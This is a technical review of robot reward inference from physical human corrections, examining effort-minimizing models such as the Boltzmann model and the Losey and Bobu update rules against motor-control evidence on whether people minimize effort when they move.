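# Effort-minimizing models of human corrections and the evidence from motor control

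## How a robot learns from being pushed

Learning from physical corrections is a branch of robotics in which a robot works out how a person wants a task done from that person's corrections, meaning the pushes, pulls and twists they apply to it during the task. To do this, the robot's software needs a model of why someone who wanted a particular outcome would push in a given direction and with a given force. Many of the models in use assume that people minimize effort, pushing no harder than the change they want requires, and that departures from this are random error. Whether people behave this way is a question for motor control, the study of how the nervous system produces movement.

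*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 conference paper by Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, gives an example that later work reused. A robot arm is moving a person's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. It carries the mug high above the table, where it would break if it slipped, so the person pushes the arm down.

### Why a compliant robot goes back

Robots that work near people generally give way to a push. The usual method is impedance control, which Hogan proposed in *Impedance Control* (1985). The controller commands a motion and also sets how the arm responds when something disturbs that motion. Van den Brandt, van Beek and Torta (2026), in *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation*, compare the result to a rubber band between the robot's hand and a moving target, which pulls harder the further the hand is from the target. In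 a slow push, the force is the stiffness (force per unit of distance) times the displacement. In a faster push, a damping term adds to this force by resisting differences in speed between the hand and the target.

Van den Brandt and colleagues set their robot arms to a fairly low stiffness of 200 newtons per metre to prevent excessive contact forces, and mention another team's setup that used 600. If the arm with the mug had the softer setting, a person would have to push down with a steady 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water, to hold the mug 10 centimetres below its planned path. The stiffer setting would require 60 newtons. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of touch and force in robot learning, describes the choice as a trade-off between following the path closely and tolerating outside forces.

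The push stretches the band but doesn't change the planned path, which stays in the controller as a series of positions. Once the person lets go, the band pulls the mug back up to that path. A softer band makes the push easier, but the arm still returns, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, object to treating the person as a disturbance. The robot computed its path to suit an objective, so if someone felt the need to intervene, both the path and the objective were wrong in that person's view. A robot that treats the push as evidence revises the objective, plans a new path from it, and carries the mug low for the rest of the task without further help. Unlike a change to the path alone, the revised objective also applies in new places, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table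 will stay close to a second table too.

The experimenters tested this with ten people and a seven-jointed arm on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it low, and keeping it away from a laptop. When the arm learned from pushes, participants used less force and spent less time pushing than when it ran impedance control alone, and the arm did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other 1.7, but they did not find the learning robot more predictable. One limitation is that all ten had technical backgrounds. A more important one here is that the experimenters showed them the path to aim for and told them to achieve it "with as little interaction as possible". The study is good evidence that learning from pushes helps when people are trying to save effort, but it doesn't show whether they would have tried to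 without the instruction.

### Features, weights and the price of a push

To learn from a push, the software needs a way to describe what the person might want. Roboticists use features, which are measured aspects of a motion, such as the mug's height above the table, its tilt, its distance from a laptop, and the length of the path. Each feature has a reward weight, a number for how much the person cares about it. If φ is the list of feature values and θ is the list of weights, the task reward is the weighted sum θ·φ. In the basic setup, the designer supplies the features, but only the person knows the weights. Reward inference means estimating those weights from what the person does. An older name for this is inverse reinforcement learning, and most earlier work on corrections takes that form, according to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026).

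Losey and colleagues, like Bajcsy and colleagues before them, then subtract a price for pushing:

r = θ·φ − λ‖u_h‖²

Here u_h is the interaction force, which in these papers means the torque that the person's push produces at each of the robot's joints. The term ‖u_h‖² is the sum of the squares of these torques, so a push twice as hard makes it four times as large. The effort penalty λ is the weight given to this sum.

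This last term has two uses. It defines part of the robot's objective, and Losey and colleagues write it separately from the other features to stress that the robot should not rely on human guidance. The same formula also serves as a model of the person doing the pushing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe the person as preferring to minimize their own effort and giving only the minimal input that will guide the robot to the right behaviour. This claim about people could be false even if the objective seems sensible for the robot.

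Nobody pushes perfectly, so the model has to allow for error. It does this with a rule borrowed from physics, the Boltzmann model, in which a person might make any push at all but becomes exponentially more likely to make one as its reward rises:

P(u_h | θ) ∝ exp(β · reward of u_h under θ)

The rationality parameter β measures how closely choices follow reward. The person pushes at random when β is zero and approaches always picking the best push as β grows towards infinity. Bobu and colleagues include β explicitly (and use costs instead of rewards, so their signs are reversed). Losey and colleagues leave it out, which is equivalent to setting it to one. They also count everything that follows from a push as part of its reward, assuming that the robot behaves well afterwards.

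As an invented example, suppose the arm has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the person values each 10 centimetres of lowering at 2 units (θ = 2), and λ is 0.0025 units per squared newton. For simplicity, the push is a single downward force, and the person chooses its size from four options.

| Push | Mug lowered by | Reward | Probability, β = 0 | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
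| 0 N | 0 cm | 0 | 25% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 10 N | 5 cm | 0.75 | 25% | 27% | 7% |
| 20 N | 10 cm | 1 | 25% | 34% | 86% |
| 30 N | 15 cm | 0.75 | 25% | 27% | 7% |

Reward inference uses this table in reverse. The robot measures a push of 20 newtons and compares how likely that push would be under different weights. Someone who cared half as much (θ = 1 instead of 2) would do best with 10 newtons. How much the robot learns from a single push depends on β. If the two weights seemed equally plausible beforehand, the 20-newton push raises the probability of θ = 2 to 56% when β is 1, and to 92% when β is 10. When β is zero, the probability stays at 50% because the push is random and carries no information about the weight.

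The effort penalty matters in a different way. Halve λ in this example, and 20 newtons becomes the best push for the person with θ = 1. The same force now points to a weaker preference, since force has become cheaper. A robot that reads strength of preference from strength of push is relying on its value of λ, and in practice the designer picks that value. (The update that robots run in real time takes shortcuts through this calculation, and they change what λ does.)

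Doubling θ and λ while halving β does not change any probability in the table, so β can be interpreted only once the scale of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues fix it by requiring θ to have length one.

### Corrections and demonstrations

A person can also teach a robot by guiding it through the whole task. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025) describes the usual setup for such a demonstration. The robot's joints are relaxed and its motors only hold up its own weight (gravity compensation), while software records where and when the person moves the arm. During a correction, by contrast, the arm is already carrying out its own plan and resists the person's push. The person changes part of what the arm is doing and leaves the rest.

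In Bobu and colleagues' model of demonstrations, the person cares only about the path, so the software learns only from where the arm went. Their model of corrections adds an effort term, so software that learns from corrections in this tradition also interprets how hard the person pushed. The effort assumption is therefore mostly a problem for corrections.

In current practice, a correction can be close to a short demonstration. In the system that *PAKT* (2026) describes, a person holds down a button to pause the robot's learned behaviour, then moves the arm by hand or with a six-axis input device, and the software adds that motion to its store of demonstrations. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, uses 876 corrections from 120 people and requires only that the person consider the corrected motion better than the motion it replaced. The moment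 at which the person stepped in also counts as evidence. Neither approach depends on a penalty for each newton of force. But for a robot that has to learn from a brief shove while it continues its task, force is a large part of the available evidence.

### The arm on the other side of the push

Pushing a robot is a motor task like any other, and a few facts about human movement bear on what a push can reveal.

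Muscles can only pull, so they work in opposing pairs, such as the biceps, which bends the elbow, and the triceps, which straightens it. A person can also tense both at once, which stiffens the joint while their turning effects cancel. Mulla and Keir (2023), in *Neuromuscular control*, count more than 70 muscles in the upper limb and 34 separate ways its joints can rotate. Because there are more muscles than movements to control, many different patterns of muscle activity produce the same force at the hand, and the 20 newtons on the mug could come from a relaxed arm or a very tense one.

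The robot's sensors cannot distinguish these, but electromyography (EMG) can help. It records muscles' electrical activity, usually to estimate how strongly the nervous system is driving them. Mulla and Keir advise caution about treating the recording as the neural command itself.

The nervous system also works with poor information. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, list three difficulties: sensory signals arrive late, noise affects both those signals and the commands to the muscles, and the senses capture only part of what is happening. The leading explanation of how people cope is that the brain uses an internal model to predict the result of each command, then adjusts the prediction as feedback arrives. The person in the robot's model, by contrast, has all the necessary information about what the robot is doing before choosing a push, an assumption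 Bobu and colleagues describe as typical. A real person sees the mug's height a little late and pushes a little differently than intended.

Optimal feedback control, a theory of how the nervous system acts under these conditions, proposes that people choose their motor commands, moment by moment, to minimize the sum of a cost for error and a cost for effort. In the simplest version, which Almani and colleagues set out, the cost at each instant is ½sᵀQs + ½aᵀRa, where s is how far the body and its surroundings are from the goal, a is the motor command, and the matrices Q and R set the weights on error and effort. The best policy is a = −Ks, a response proportional to the current estimate of the error. The gain K increases as error is weighted more heavily relative to effort. Errors that do not affect the goal add nothing to the cost, so the policy does not correct them, a prediction known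 as the minimum intervention principle. Effort is the traditional choice for the second cost, but there are others. Mulla and Keir point out that a limb that had to be as stiff as possible, to hold still against disturbances, would need a drastically different pattern of muscle activity from one that was saving effort.

This formula looks a lot like the roboticists' reward. Both trade success at the task against a squared quantity that stands for effort. But λ‖u_h‖² penalizes the net torque that reaches the robot's joints, while aᵀRa penalizes the commands sent to the person's muscles. If two people apply the same 20 newtons, one relaxed and one tense, their penalties are the same under λ‖u_h‖² and very different under aᵀRa.

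The two fields also tend to use their formulas in opposite directions. A motor neuroscientist usually proposes a cost function, predicts a movement and checks it against what people do, so a bad effort term leads to a failed prediction. A roboticist starts from the movement and solves for what the person wants, taking the effort term as given. If that term is wrong, the estimate of the person's preferences can be wrong without the roboticist noticing.

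## What the effort assumption does in the learning rule

Applying the full Boltzmann model is too slow for a robot that has to respond in the middle of a push. For every possible set of weights, the software would have to evaluate every push the person might have made, including what the robot would do after each one. Losey and colleagues needed an answer within milliseconds to seconds, so they derived a rule that compares only two paths. Their derivation includes a penalty on effort, but it cancels out before the final rule. Bobu and colleagues instead use effort to decide how far the robot should trust a push.

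### From a push to new weights

The robot starts with a planned path, ξ_r, a list of positions from start to goal. This is the best path under its current estimate of the weights, θ̂. When the person pushes, the software bends the path in the direction of the push:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

Here U_h is a list as long as the path, with the push u_h at the present moment and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a push of a given size bends the path, and the matrix A sets how the bend spreads along it. If A had no effect, the push would shift a single position and leave a spike in the path. Losey and colleagues use a version of A that links each position to its neighbours, and they keep the start and goal fixed. On a path of five evenly spaced positions, a push that lowers the middle one by 10 centimetres also lowers the positions on either side by 5.

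The bending step comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), where the bent path becomes the robot's new plan. Losey and colleagues instead treat the bent path as evidence, assuming it is roughly the path the person wants. In their simulations, this took fewer corrections than bending alone, which makes local changes that have to accumulate. But the person only pushes at one moment, and the robot computes the rest of the bent path from μ and A.

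The software then adds up each feature along a path to get a total, Φ(ξ), so the task reward for the whole path is θ·Φ(ξ). The model of the person becomes:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The effort penalty remains, but it now increases with the distance between the two paths, which the bending formula relates to the size of the push.

To turn this expression into a probability, the software has to divide it by a normalizer, the total of the same expression over every path the person might have wanted. That total is the expensive part. Losey and colleagues estimate it with Laplace's method, which replaces a complicated total with a bell curve around a peak, and they put the peak at the robot's own plan. The model then simplifies to:

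P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − θ·Φ(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

They also assume that the true weights are probably close to the current estimate, with a bell curve of variance α around θ̂. Taking logarithms, the best new estimate is the θ that maximizes:

θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖² − ‖θ − θ̂‖²/2α

The middle term does not contain θ. It lowers the score of every candidate by the same amount, so it has no influence on which candidate wins. Setting the slope with respect to θ to zero gives the update:

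θ̂_new = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

If the bent path has more of some feature than the plan did, the weight on that feature goes up in proportion to the difference. For example, if α is 0.5 and a feature that measures how low the mug travels rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the weight on low carrying rises by 0.1. The robot then replans with the new weights and, if the person is still pushing, repeats the process at the next time step. Losey and colleagues replan the whole path from the start, rather than from wherever the person has moved the arm, so that the arm keeps resisting. Without that resistance, the person could not feel what the robot now plans to do or whether it needs more correction.

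Pushing twice as hard bends the path twice as far, which doubles the update for any feature that changes in proportion to the bend. The robot therefore still treats a stronger push as a stronger preference, but μ and α, not λ, determine how large an update a given force produces. The designer chooses those two numbers as well.

The rule also gives credit to every feature that changed. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of someone dragging an arm away from a laptop, which also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. (Losey and colleagues have a second version of the rule that updates one feature at a time.)

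### The same rule without effort

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, derive the same update without an effort term. They assume only that the corrected path is better than the original, so θ·Φ(ξ_h) > θ·Φ(ξ_r). Adjusting the robot's weights by one small step in the direction that widens this gap gives the formula above, which earlier machine learning work calls the Preference Perceptron.

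This assumes much less about people. Someone can push crookedly or harder than necessary, and the update is still justified as long as the bent path is an improvement. Wang starts from the same comparison and points out that a corrected motion may only be an acceptable recovery from a bad position, better than what the robot was about to do but not what the person wants overall.

One of Losey and colleagues' simulations gives some support for this tolerance. The simulated person guided the robot back to the desired path whenever its error passed a threshold, rather than weighing effort against reward. The rule did somewhat worse than a fuller calculation that tracked the probability of each candidate weight, and both did far better than a robot that did not learn. Results were similar when the simulated person followed the Boltzmann model instead, with a normalized regret (a measure of lost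 reward) of 0.62 for the rule and 0.55 for the fuller calculation. But the experimenters had chosen α so that the rule's first update matched the fuller calculation when the person followed the model. The comparison doesn't, then, show how the rule performs when α is badly wrong.

### What the shortcut leaves out

A case with one dimension shows what happens to effort without the shortcut. Let d be the distance the person moves the robot, and let the reward be θd − λd². The best push is the one where another centimetre would cost as much as it gains, which is where θ − 2λd = 0. The person therefore moves the robot by d = θ/2λ, and a robot that observes d infers:

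θ = 2λd

In the earlier mug example, with d measured in steps of 10 centimetres, the weight on effort works out to λ = 1. The 20-newton push lowers the mug by one step, so the robot infers θ = 2. If the designer had set λ to 2, the robot would have inferred θ = 4 from the same push, and the push provides no evidence about which value is right.

If an error in λ multiplied every weight by the same factor, the best path would stay the same. But designers often fix one weight to set the scale, as Losey and colleagues do in their simulations with the weight on the length of the path. Overestimating λ then makes the robot care too much about carrying the mug low compared with taking a short route. (Errors that distort several weights by different amounts are a separate problem.)

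The robot's estimate also depends on the arm's stiffness. On an arm three times as stiff, lowering the mug by the same 10 centimetres takes three times the force and incurs nine times the penalty, so the robot would infer θ = 18. This is correct if people trade height against squared force, because only someone who cared a great deal about the height would push that hard. If people instead move the mug to where they want it, using whatever force that takes, their preference is the same on both arms but the robot's estimates differ by a factor of nine.

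Losey and colleagues' rule lacks this dependence because of its shortcut for the normalizer. In the one-dimensional case, the exact normalizer is proportional to exp(θ²/4λ). It grows quickly with θ, so dividing by it lowers the probability of large weights, since someone who cared that much would have pushed further. This factor is the only place where θ and λ appear together, and the shortcut removes it by putting the peak of the bell curve at the robot's plan. That would be accurate for a person who agreed with the robot's current weights, but such a person would have no reason to push.

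Other approximations keep it. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, also use Laplace's method, but they centre the bell curve on what the person did and keep the slope of the reward at that point. They designed the method for demonstrations. Their approximate log likelihood is:

½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½log|−H| + a constant

Here g is the slope of the reward and H is its curvature. For the reward θd − λd², the slope is θ − 2λd and the curvature is −2λ, so the first term equals −(θ − 2λd)²/4λ. This is highest when θ = 2λd, which is the exact answer. So effort disappears because of where Losey and colleagues centred their approximation, not because of learning from pushes in general.

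The difference grows when the person repeats a push. Suppose the robot begins with a weight of zero, α is 0.5, λ is 1, and the person makes the same 10-centimetre correction several times to a plan that never changes.

| Number of identical pushes | Weight from the shortcut | Weight from the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.67 |

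The exact calculation approaches 2, while the shortcut adds 0.5 every time, without limit. In practice the plan does change after each push, and the person stops once the mug is low enough, which limits the total as the normalizer would have. This probably explains much of why the rule can work without a correct weight on effort. Stopping is less of a safeguard when the person gets only one brief chance to push, because μ and α then determine the size of the whole answer.

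### Using wasted effort to judge a push

Under the simple rule, the robot cannot ignore a push. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm away because it is too close to them. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. The push also changes the arm's height, so the robot infers a preference about distance from the table that the person never meant to express.

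They solve this by asking whether the push was an efficient way to change the feature. They propose that a relevant correction gives the robot information "while also minimizing human effort". If the person could have produced the same change in height with a much smaller push, they were probably trying to change something else.

To make this fast enough, Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first chooses the feature values that the corrected path should have, and then chooses a push that produces them. All pushes that produce the same feature values earn the same task reward, so the reward cancels when these pushes are compared, and only effort is left. Losey and colleagues instead compare different weights for a single push, so effort cancels in their derivation.

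The software searches for the smallest push, u*, that would have bent the path to the same feature values. It then measures how much more effort the actual push took. After another Laplace approximation, this time centred on u*, the log probability of the actual push is:

−βλ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + a constant

The number k is how many separate components a push has, such as seven for an arm with seven joints. The first term favours a small β if the person wasted a lot of effort, and the second favours a large one. They balance at:

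β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In this method, the robot estimates β anew from each push instead of using a fixed value. The estimate measures how well the robot's features can explain the push.

For example, suppose a push has two components, down and sideways, so k = 2, and λ is 1 per squared newton. The robot's only feature is height, and only the downward force changes it. The smallest push with the same effect on height therefore has the same downward component and no sideways component.

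| Downward force | Sideways force | Extra squared force | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 3 N | 109 − 100 = 9 | 0.11 |
| 10 N | 6 N | 136 − 100 = 36 | 0.028 |
| 20 N | 6 N | 436 − 400 = 36 | 0.028 |
| 2 N | 3 N | 13 − 4 = 9 | 0.11 |

Doubling the sideways force from 3 to 6 newtons cuts β̂ to a quarter. The last two rows show that β̂ depends on the absolute amount of wasted force, regardless of its share of the push. A push of 20 newtons down and 6 sideways has the same direction as one of 10 down and 3 sideways, but its β̂ is a quarter as large. A push of 2 newtons down and 3 sideways is mostly sideways, but it gets the same β̂ as the first row. If people's errors grow with the force they use, the robot will assign lower confidence to harder pushes.

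### From a low score to a smaller update

A value such as 0.11 has no meaning in isolation, so Bobu and colleagues calibrate it. They collect pushes whose purpose they know, calculate β̂ for each, and fit one curve to the pushes that the robot's features can explain and another to those they cannot. When a new push arrives, the robot compares its β̂ with the two curves and calculates a share w, between zero and one, for how likely it is that its features explain the correction. The size of the change in the features also affects w. With rewards in place of their costs, the update becomes:

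θ̂_new = θ̂ + αw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

If w is one, this is the ordinary rule. As w approaches zero, the robot barely changes its weights. Effort therefore determines how much of the update the robot applies, while α and the change in the features determine the size of a full update.

The numerical value of λ matters very little. Doubling it halves every β̂, both in the calibration data and in use, so the comparison doesn't change. The 2018 paper leaves λ out of the formula. The method does depend on the assumption behind λ, that squared force measures the effort of a push and that people avoid using more effort than they need to. Calibration can't correct an error in that assumption if, for instance, people push efficiently in some situations and inefficiently in others.

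In practice, the search for u* can also fail if it starts from a poor guess. Another setting, ν, controls how much the features should vary when a push has nothing to do with them. If ν is much too high or too low, the robot goes back to learning from everything. The designer has to tune ν by hand with the calibration data.

### The evidence from Bobu and colleagues' experiments

The calibration data came from 12 people who interacted with a seven-jointed robot arm while it carried a cup. The experimenters asked them to step in only once per run and to correct one thing at a time: the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The robot did not learn during these runs. Bobu and colleagues later calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about some of these features and not others, so whether a given push counted as explainable could change from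 one analysis to another.

β̂ was significantly higher for explainable pushes (p = 0.0017) and close to zero for the others. Those other pushes still noticeably changed the features in the robot's model, enough for the robot to learn the wrong thing with the simple rule.

This is good evidence that β̂ carries some information about what a person is trying to correct, but much weaker evidence that people minimize effort. The result requires only that people waste less force on the feature they are aiming at than on one they are not, and both groups could be far from the smallest push. β̂ also varied widely among the explainable pushes, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to differences in how well people performed. Some of that variation could equally come from people who pushed exactly as they intended but were not trying to use the least force.

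A user study with another 12 people, ten with technical backgrounds, then tested the method while the robot was learning. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the robot's path and the path they should teach it, practised once, and then did two recorded rounds with each learning method, without knowing how the methods worked.

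| Measure | Robot lacked the relevant feature | Robot had the relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret (gap in features between the desired path and the actual one) | Lower with β̂ (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | Lower with β̂ (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it the feature it lacks.

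The study shows that discounting inefficient pushes can help when a feature is missing and does no measurable harm when none is, at least in simple tasks where the experimenters had told people what to teach. But β̂ can be low either because the robot lacks the feature the person cares about or because the model of how people push is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell these apart. If someone corrects a feature the robot already represents but pushes inefficiently for another reason, the robot will discount corrections it should have learned from.

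### Four premises about people

A robot that uses θ = 2λd to interpret the size of a push, or β̂ to interpret its efficiency, relies on four premises that experiments on human movement can test.

1. Effort is the force that the robot measures. The penalty adds up squared torques at the robot's joints, so it depends on the robot's levers as well as on the person's hand. Ten newtons applied half a metre from a joint's axis produce a torque of 5 newton-metres, while the same ten newtons applied 10 centimetres away produce 1, and the penalties differ by a factor of 25. Muscle activity that adds no net force costs nothing in this calculation.

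2. People choose the cheapest correction that achieves the change they want. The smallest push, u*, is the model's prediction for someone who makes no mistakes. Any force beyond it counts as waste, whatever the person's reason for using it.

3. Departures from the cheapest correction are random and alike in all directions. Three newtons of needless force lower β̂ by the same amount whether they point left, right or towards the person's body. Losey and O'Malley make a related assumption, that errors in the corrected features average out to zero, but they note that this may not hold in practice and run simulations with biased corrections.

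4. A correction reflects what the person wants now, and not how they moved before. The probability of a push depends on the person's weights and the robot's current plan, with no term for earlier pushes. Losey and colleagues treat successive pushes as independent pieces of evidence about the weights, so if someone repeats a push only because they have just made it several times, the robot counts each repetition as further evidence of what they want.

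## What counts as effort, and whether planned movements minimize it

Designing a robot to learn from the force of a push means assuming that people try to minimize force. Movement researchers use the word "effort" for at least four quantities, and a person can lower one while raising another. They also disagree about whether people minimize any of these quantities, even in a simple reach across a table with nothing in the way.

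### Four quantities called effort

External force is the force the hand applies to something outside the body. A robot's sensors measure it directly as torque at the joints, and it is the only one of the four that appears in the term λ‖u_h‖².

Muscle activation is how strongly the nervous system drives each muscle, on a scale from zero to one. Researchers estimate it with EMG. Modellers often approximate effort by raising each muscle's activation, a, to a power p and adding up the results (Σaᵖ). When p is 2, one muscle working at 0.4 gives an effort of 0.16, while two muscles sharing the job at 0.2 each give a total of 0.08, so spreading the load lowers the estimated effort.

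Metabolic energy is the chemical energy the body uses. Researchers calculate it from the oxygen a person takes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out, then subtract the resting rate. The result covers the whole body, including the muscles that hold the trunk steady.

Felt effort is how hard an action seems to the person doing it, and researchers measure it by asking that person. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* (Faity, Mottet and colleagues, 2021) cites an argument that only a cost based on subjective feeling makes sense for a nervous system, but sees no consensus on what the cost should contain.

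Holding an arm out without touching anything shows how much these can differ. Among the 26 young adults that Faity and colleagues tested, this took about 13% of the shoulder's maximum torque. If the person then relaxed the shoulder and let the outstretched arm rest on a robot, the hand would press down with about 13 newtons. This estimate uses the typical arm masses and lengths for a 65-kilogram person in *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters* (Muramatsu, Kagawa and Ogihara, 2026).

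| Quantity | Arm held out, touching nothing | Relaxed arm resting on the robot | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External force | 0 N | About 13 N | The robot's sensors |
| Muscle activation | Enough for 13% of maximum shoulder torque | Close to zero | EMG |
| Metabolic energy | Above the resting rate | Close to the resting rate | Breath analysis |
| Felt effort | Grows as the arm tires | Low | The person's own report |

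The effort penalty is zero for the arm in the air and positive for the arm at rest, while the other three measures rank them in the opposite order. The resting arm could also mislead a robot. On the softer robot arm from the mug example, 13 newtons would lower the mug by about 6 centimetres, and the robot would infer that the person prefers the mug carried low when they were only tired.

Muscular effort also depends on how strong the person is. Faity and colleagues asked seated participants to reach for a ball, both empty-handed and with a dumbbell that brought the load on the shoulder to 75% of its maximum. The trunk contributed 11% of the reach when participants were empty-handed and 27.5% with the dumbbell, when they leaned and turned. This reduced the torque at the shoulder to 60% of its maximum, compared with 74% when they were asked to keep the trunk still. Participants could lean less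 when asked, so the dumbbell did not force them to lean as much as they did. They moved a heavier part of the body to relieve muscles that were near their limit, which fits a penalty that rises steeply with muscle activation, although the experiment did not establish that the new posture was the best one. A penalty in newtons does not account for strength, so it penalizes a 20-newton push equally for a weightlifter and for someone recovering from a stroke.

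### Four explanations for a smooth reach

Most tests of minimization use reaching movements that people plan in advance and complete without interruption, unlike the corrections they make partway through a movement. The hand usually travels in a roughly straight line, and its speed rises and falls in a bell-shaped curve. Theories differ on what people minimize to produce this pattern:

- Minimum jerk: abrupt changes in the hand's acceleration. This always predicts a straight path, since it ignores the arm's weight and any outside forces.
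- Minimum variance: scatter in where the hand ends up. Jerky movements need larger motor commands, and signal-dependent noise (random error in muscle output that grows with the command) makes them less accurate.
- Minimum torque change: abrupt changes in the torques τ at the shoulder and elbow. The cost is ½∫‖dτ/dt‖²dt over the whole movement, and the cheapest path is often curved.
- Minimum energy: the mechanical work or metabolic energy that the movement takes.

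The energy theory had trouble explaining why human arm movements have a smooth, bell-shaped speed curve. Models that minimize mechanical work or squared muscle force don't predict one. Wong, Cluff and Kuo (2021), in *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, proposed that such models leave out some of the energy a movement uses. The body has to pump calcium to switch a muscle on and off, and they expected this to take more energy when force changes quickly. Jerky movements would then use more energy than smooth ones.

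To isolate this cost, the experimenters had 10 adults swing both arms from side to side in time with a metronome while an exoskeleton carried the arms' weight. Mechanical power is proportional to A²f³, where A is the size of the swing and f its frequency. The experimenters kept the power constant by shrinking the swing from 12.5 to 3.5 degrees, in proportion to f^(−3/2), as the beat rose from 0.58 to 1.36 cycles per second. The rate at which torque changes is proportional to Af³, so it still rose in proportion to f^(3/2). The extra cost per cycle should rise in the same proportion, so with f cycles each second, the extra cost per second should rise as f^(5/2).

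Net metabolic power increased from 5.3 to 19 watts, while mechanical power stayed at about 1.2 watts. Wong and colleagues attribute 6% of the energy used at the slowest beat, and 74% at the fastest, to changes in force. They then used their energy measurements from the swings to calculate how to make a single 30-centimetre reach with the least energy. The predicted speed curve was bell-shaped and correlated with people's actual reaches at 0.99, compared with 0.82 for a model that minimized squared muscle activation.

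This is good evidence about how much energy movements use, but weaker evidence about why people choose them. The metronome and the targets determined the swings, and the minimum-variance model predicts almost the same reach. Wong and colleagues suggest that accuracy may dominate in fast, precise movements and energy in slower ones. They also say that reaching while interacting with objects needs separate tests, and pushing a robot is one such interaction.

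### Evidence that people economize

In *Reduction of Metabolic Cost during Motor Learning of Arm Reaching Dynamics*, Huang, Kram and Ahmed (2012) tested whether people use less energy to move when they have the chance to learn. They measured the energy use of 15 people, who breathed through a mouthpiece while making 20-centimetre reaches with a robotic handle. After 200 ordinary reaches, the robot began to push the hand sideways, with a force that increased with the hand's speed. This kind of disturbance, called a curl field, is a standard tool for studying how people learn new movements. Participants made 500 reaches in it, with a short break halfway.

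| Measure | Start of training | Before the break | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from a straight path | 8.8 cm | 1.7 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Force applied to counter the robot | 5.4 N | 13.2 N | 15.3 N |
| Net metabolic power per kilogram | 0.54 W | 0.50 W | 0.43 W |

Metabolic power fell by 20% overall while the force participants applied nearly tripled. After the break, metabolic power fell in 13 of the 15 participants. During that time, neither muscle activity nor co-contraction (opposing muscles tensing together) changed significantly in the seven whose muscles the experimenters recorded, though electrodes on the skin over six arm muscles may have missed some changes. A robot that used force to measure effort would have registered an increase.

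Part of the 20% drop may be unrelated to learning the curl field, because metabolic power also fell by about 0.1 watts per kilogram during the first 200 reaches, before the robot had pushed anyone. The drop from the end of one training block to the end of the next is more convincing because it compares the same stage of each block, and ordinary reaching took about the same metabolic power after training as before. But a drop in metabolic power only shows that people became more economical, not that they had reached the minimum or were heading for it.

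Some evidence for minimization concerns details other than the smoothness of the hand's path. When people point to a location, the arm's final posture depends on where the hand started, and Soechting and colleagues (1995) found that minimizing energy predicted these postures. *The Inactivation Principle* (2008) proves mathematically that someone who minimizes absolute work (which counts braking as well as pushing) should let opposing muscles go quiet briefly midway through a fast movement. Muscle recordings from fast vertical arm movements showed these quiet periods.

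*Energy Constraints Determine the Selection of Reaching Movement Trajectories in Macaque Monkeys* (Jana, Condro and colleagues, 2025) followed practice for much longer. It analysed 20 sessions from one monkey and 42 from another, spread over several months, in which the animals made 19 different movements between targets. Kinetic energy, summed over each movement, was lower in the last ten sessions than in the first ten, but the paths did not consistently become straighter or closer to the path with the least energy.

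Jana and colleagues then calculated the kinetic energy of each movement for paths with different amounts of curvature. The monkeys' later paths tended to lie where a slightly different path would have taken about the same energy, often some distance from the minimum-energy path. The researchers call this a safe range and suggest that it balances saving energy with tolerating variation. It predicted the late paths better than either the minimum-energy path or a straight line did. But they calculated the range only within the curvatures each monkey had produced, which gave it an advantage over the other two predictions. Kinetic energy is also distinct from the other four quantities. It depends on how fast the arm segments turn, so it would be zero for an arm held still, even with every muscle tense.

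### Straight reaches that cost more

A direct way to test whether people minimize effort is to make their usual path take more effort than another. Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2010), in *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements*, had people reach with a robotic handle whose forces made the lowest-energy path very different from their usual one. After long exposure, participants still moved as they had without the forces, using substantially more energy than necessary. Zahed and Berniker (2018), in *Visual feedback of hand and target location does not explain the tendency*, report that people return to straight reaches even after practising a curved path that takes less effort.

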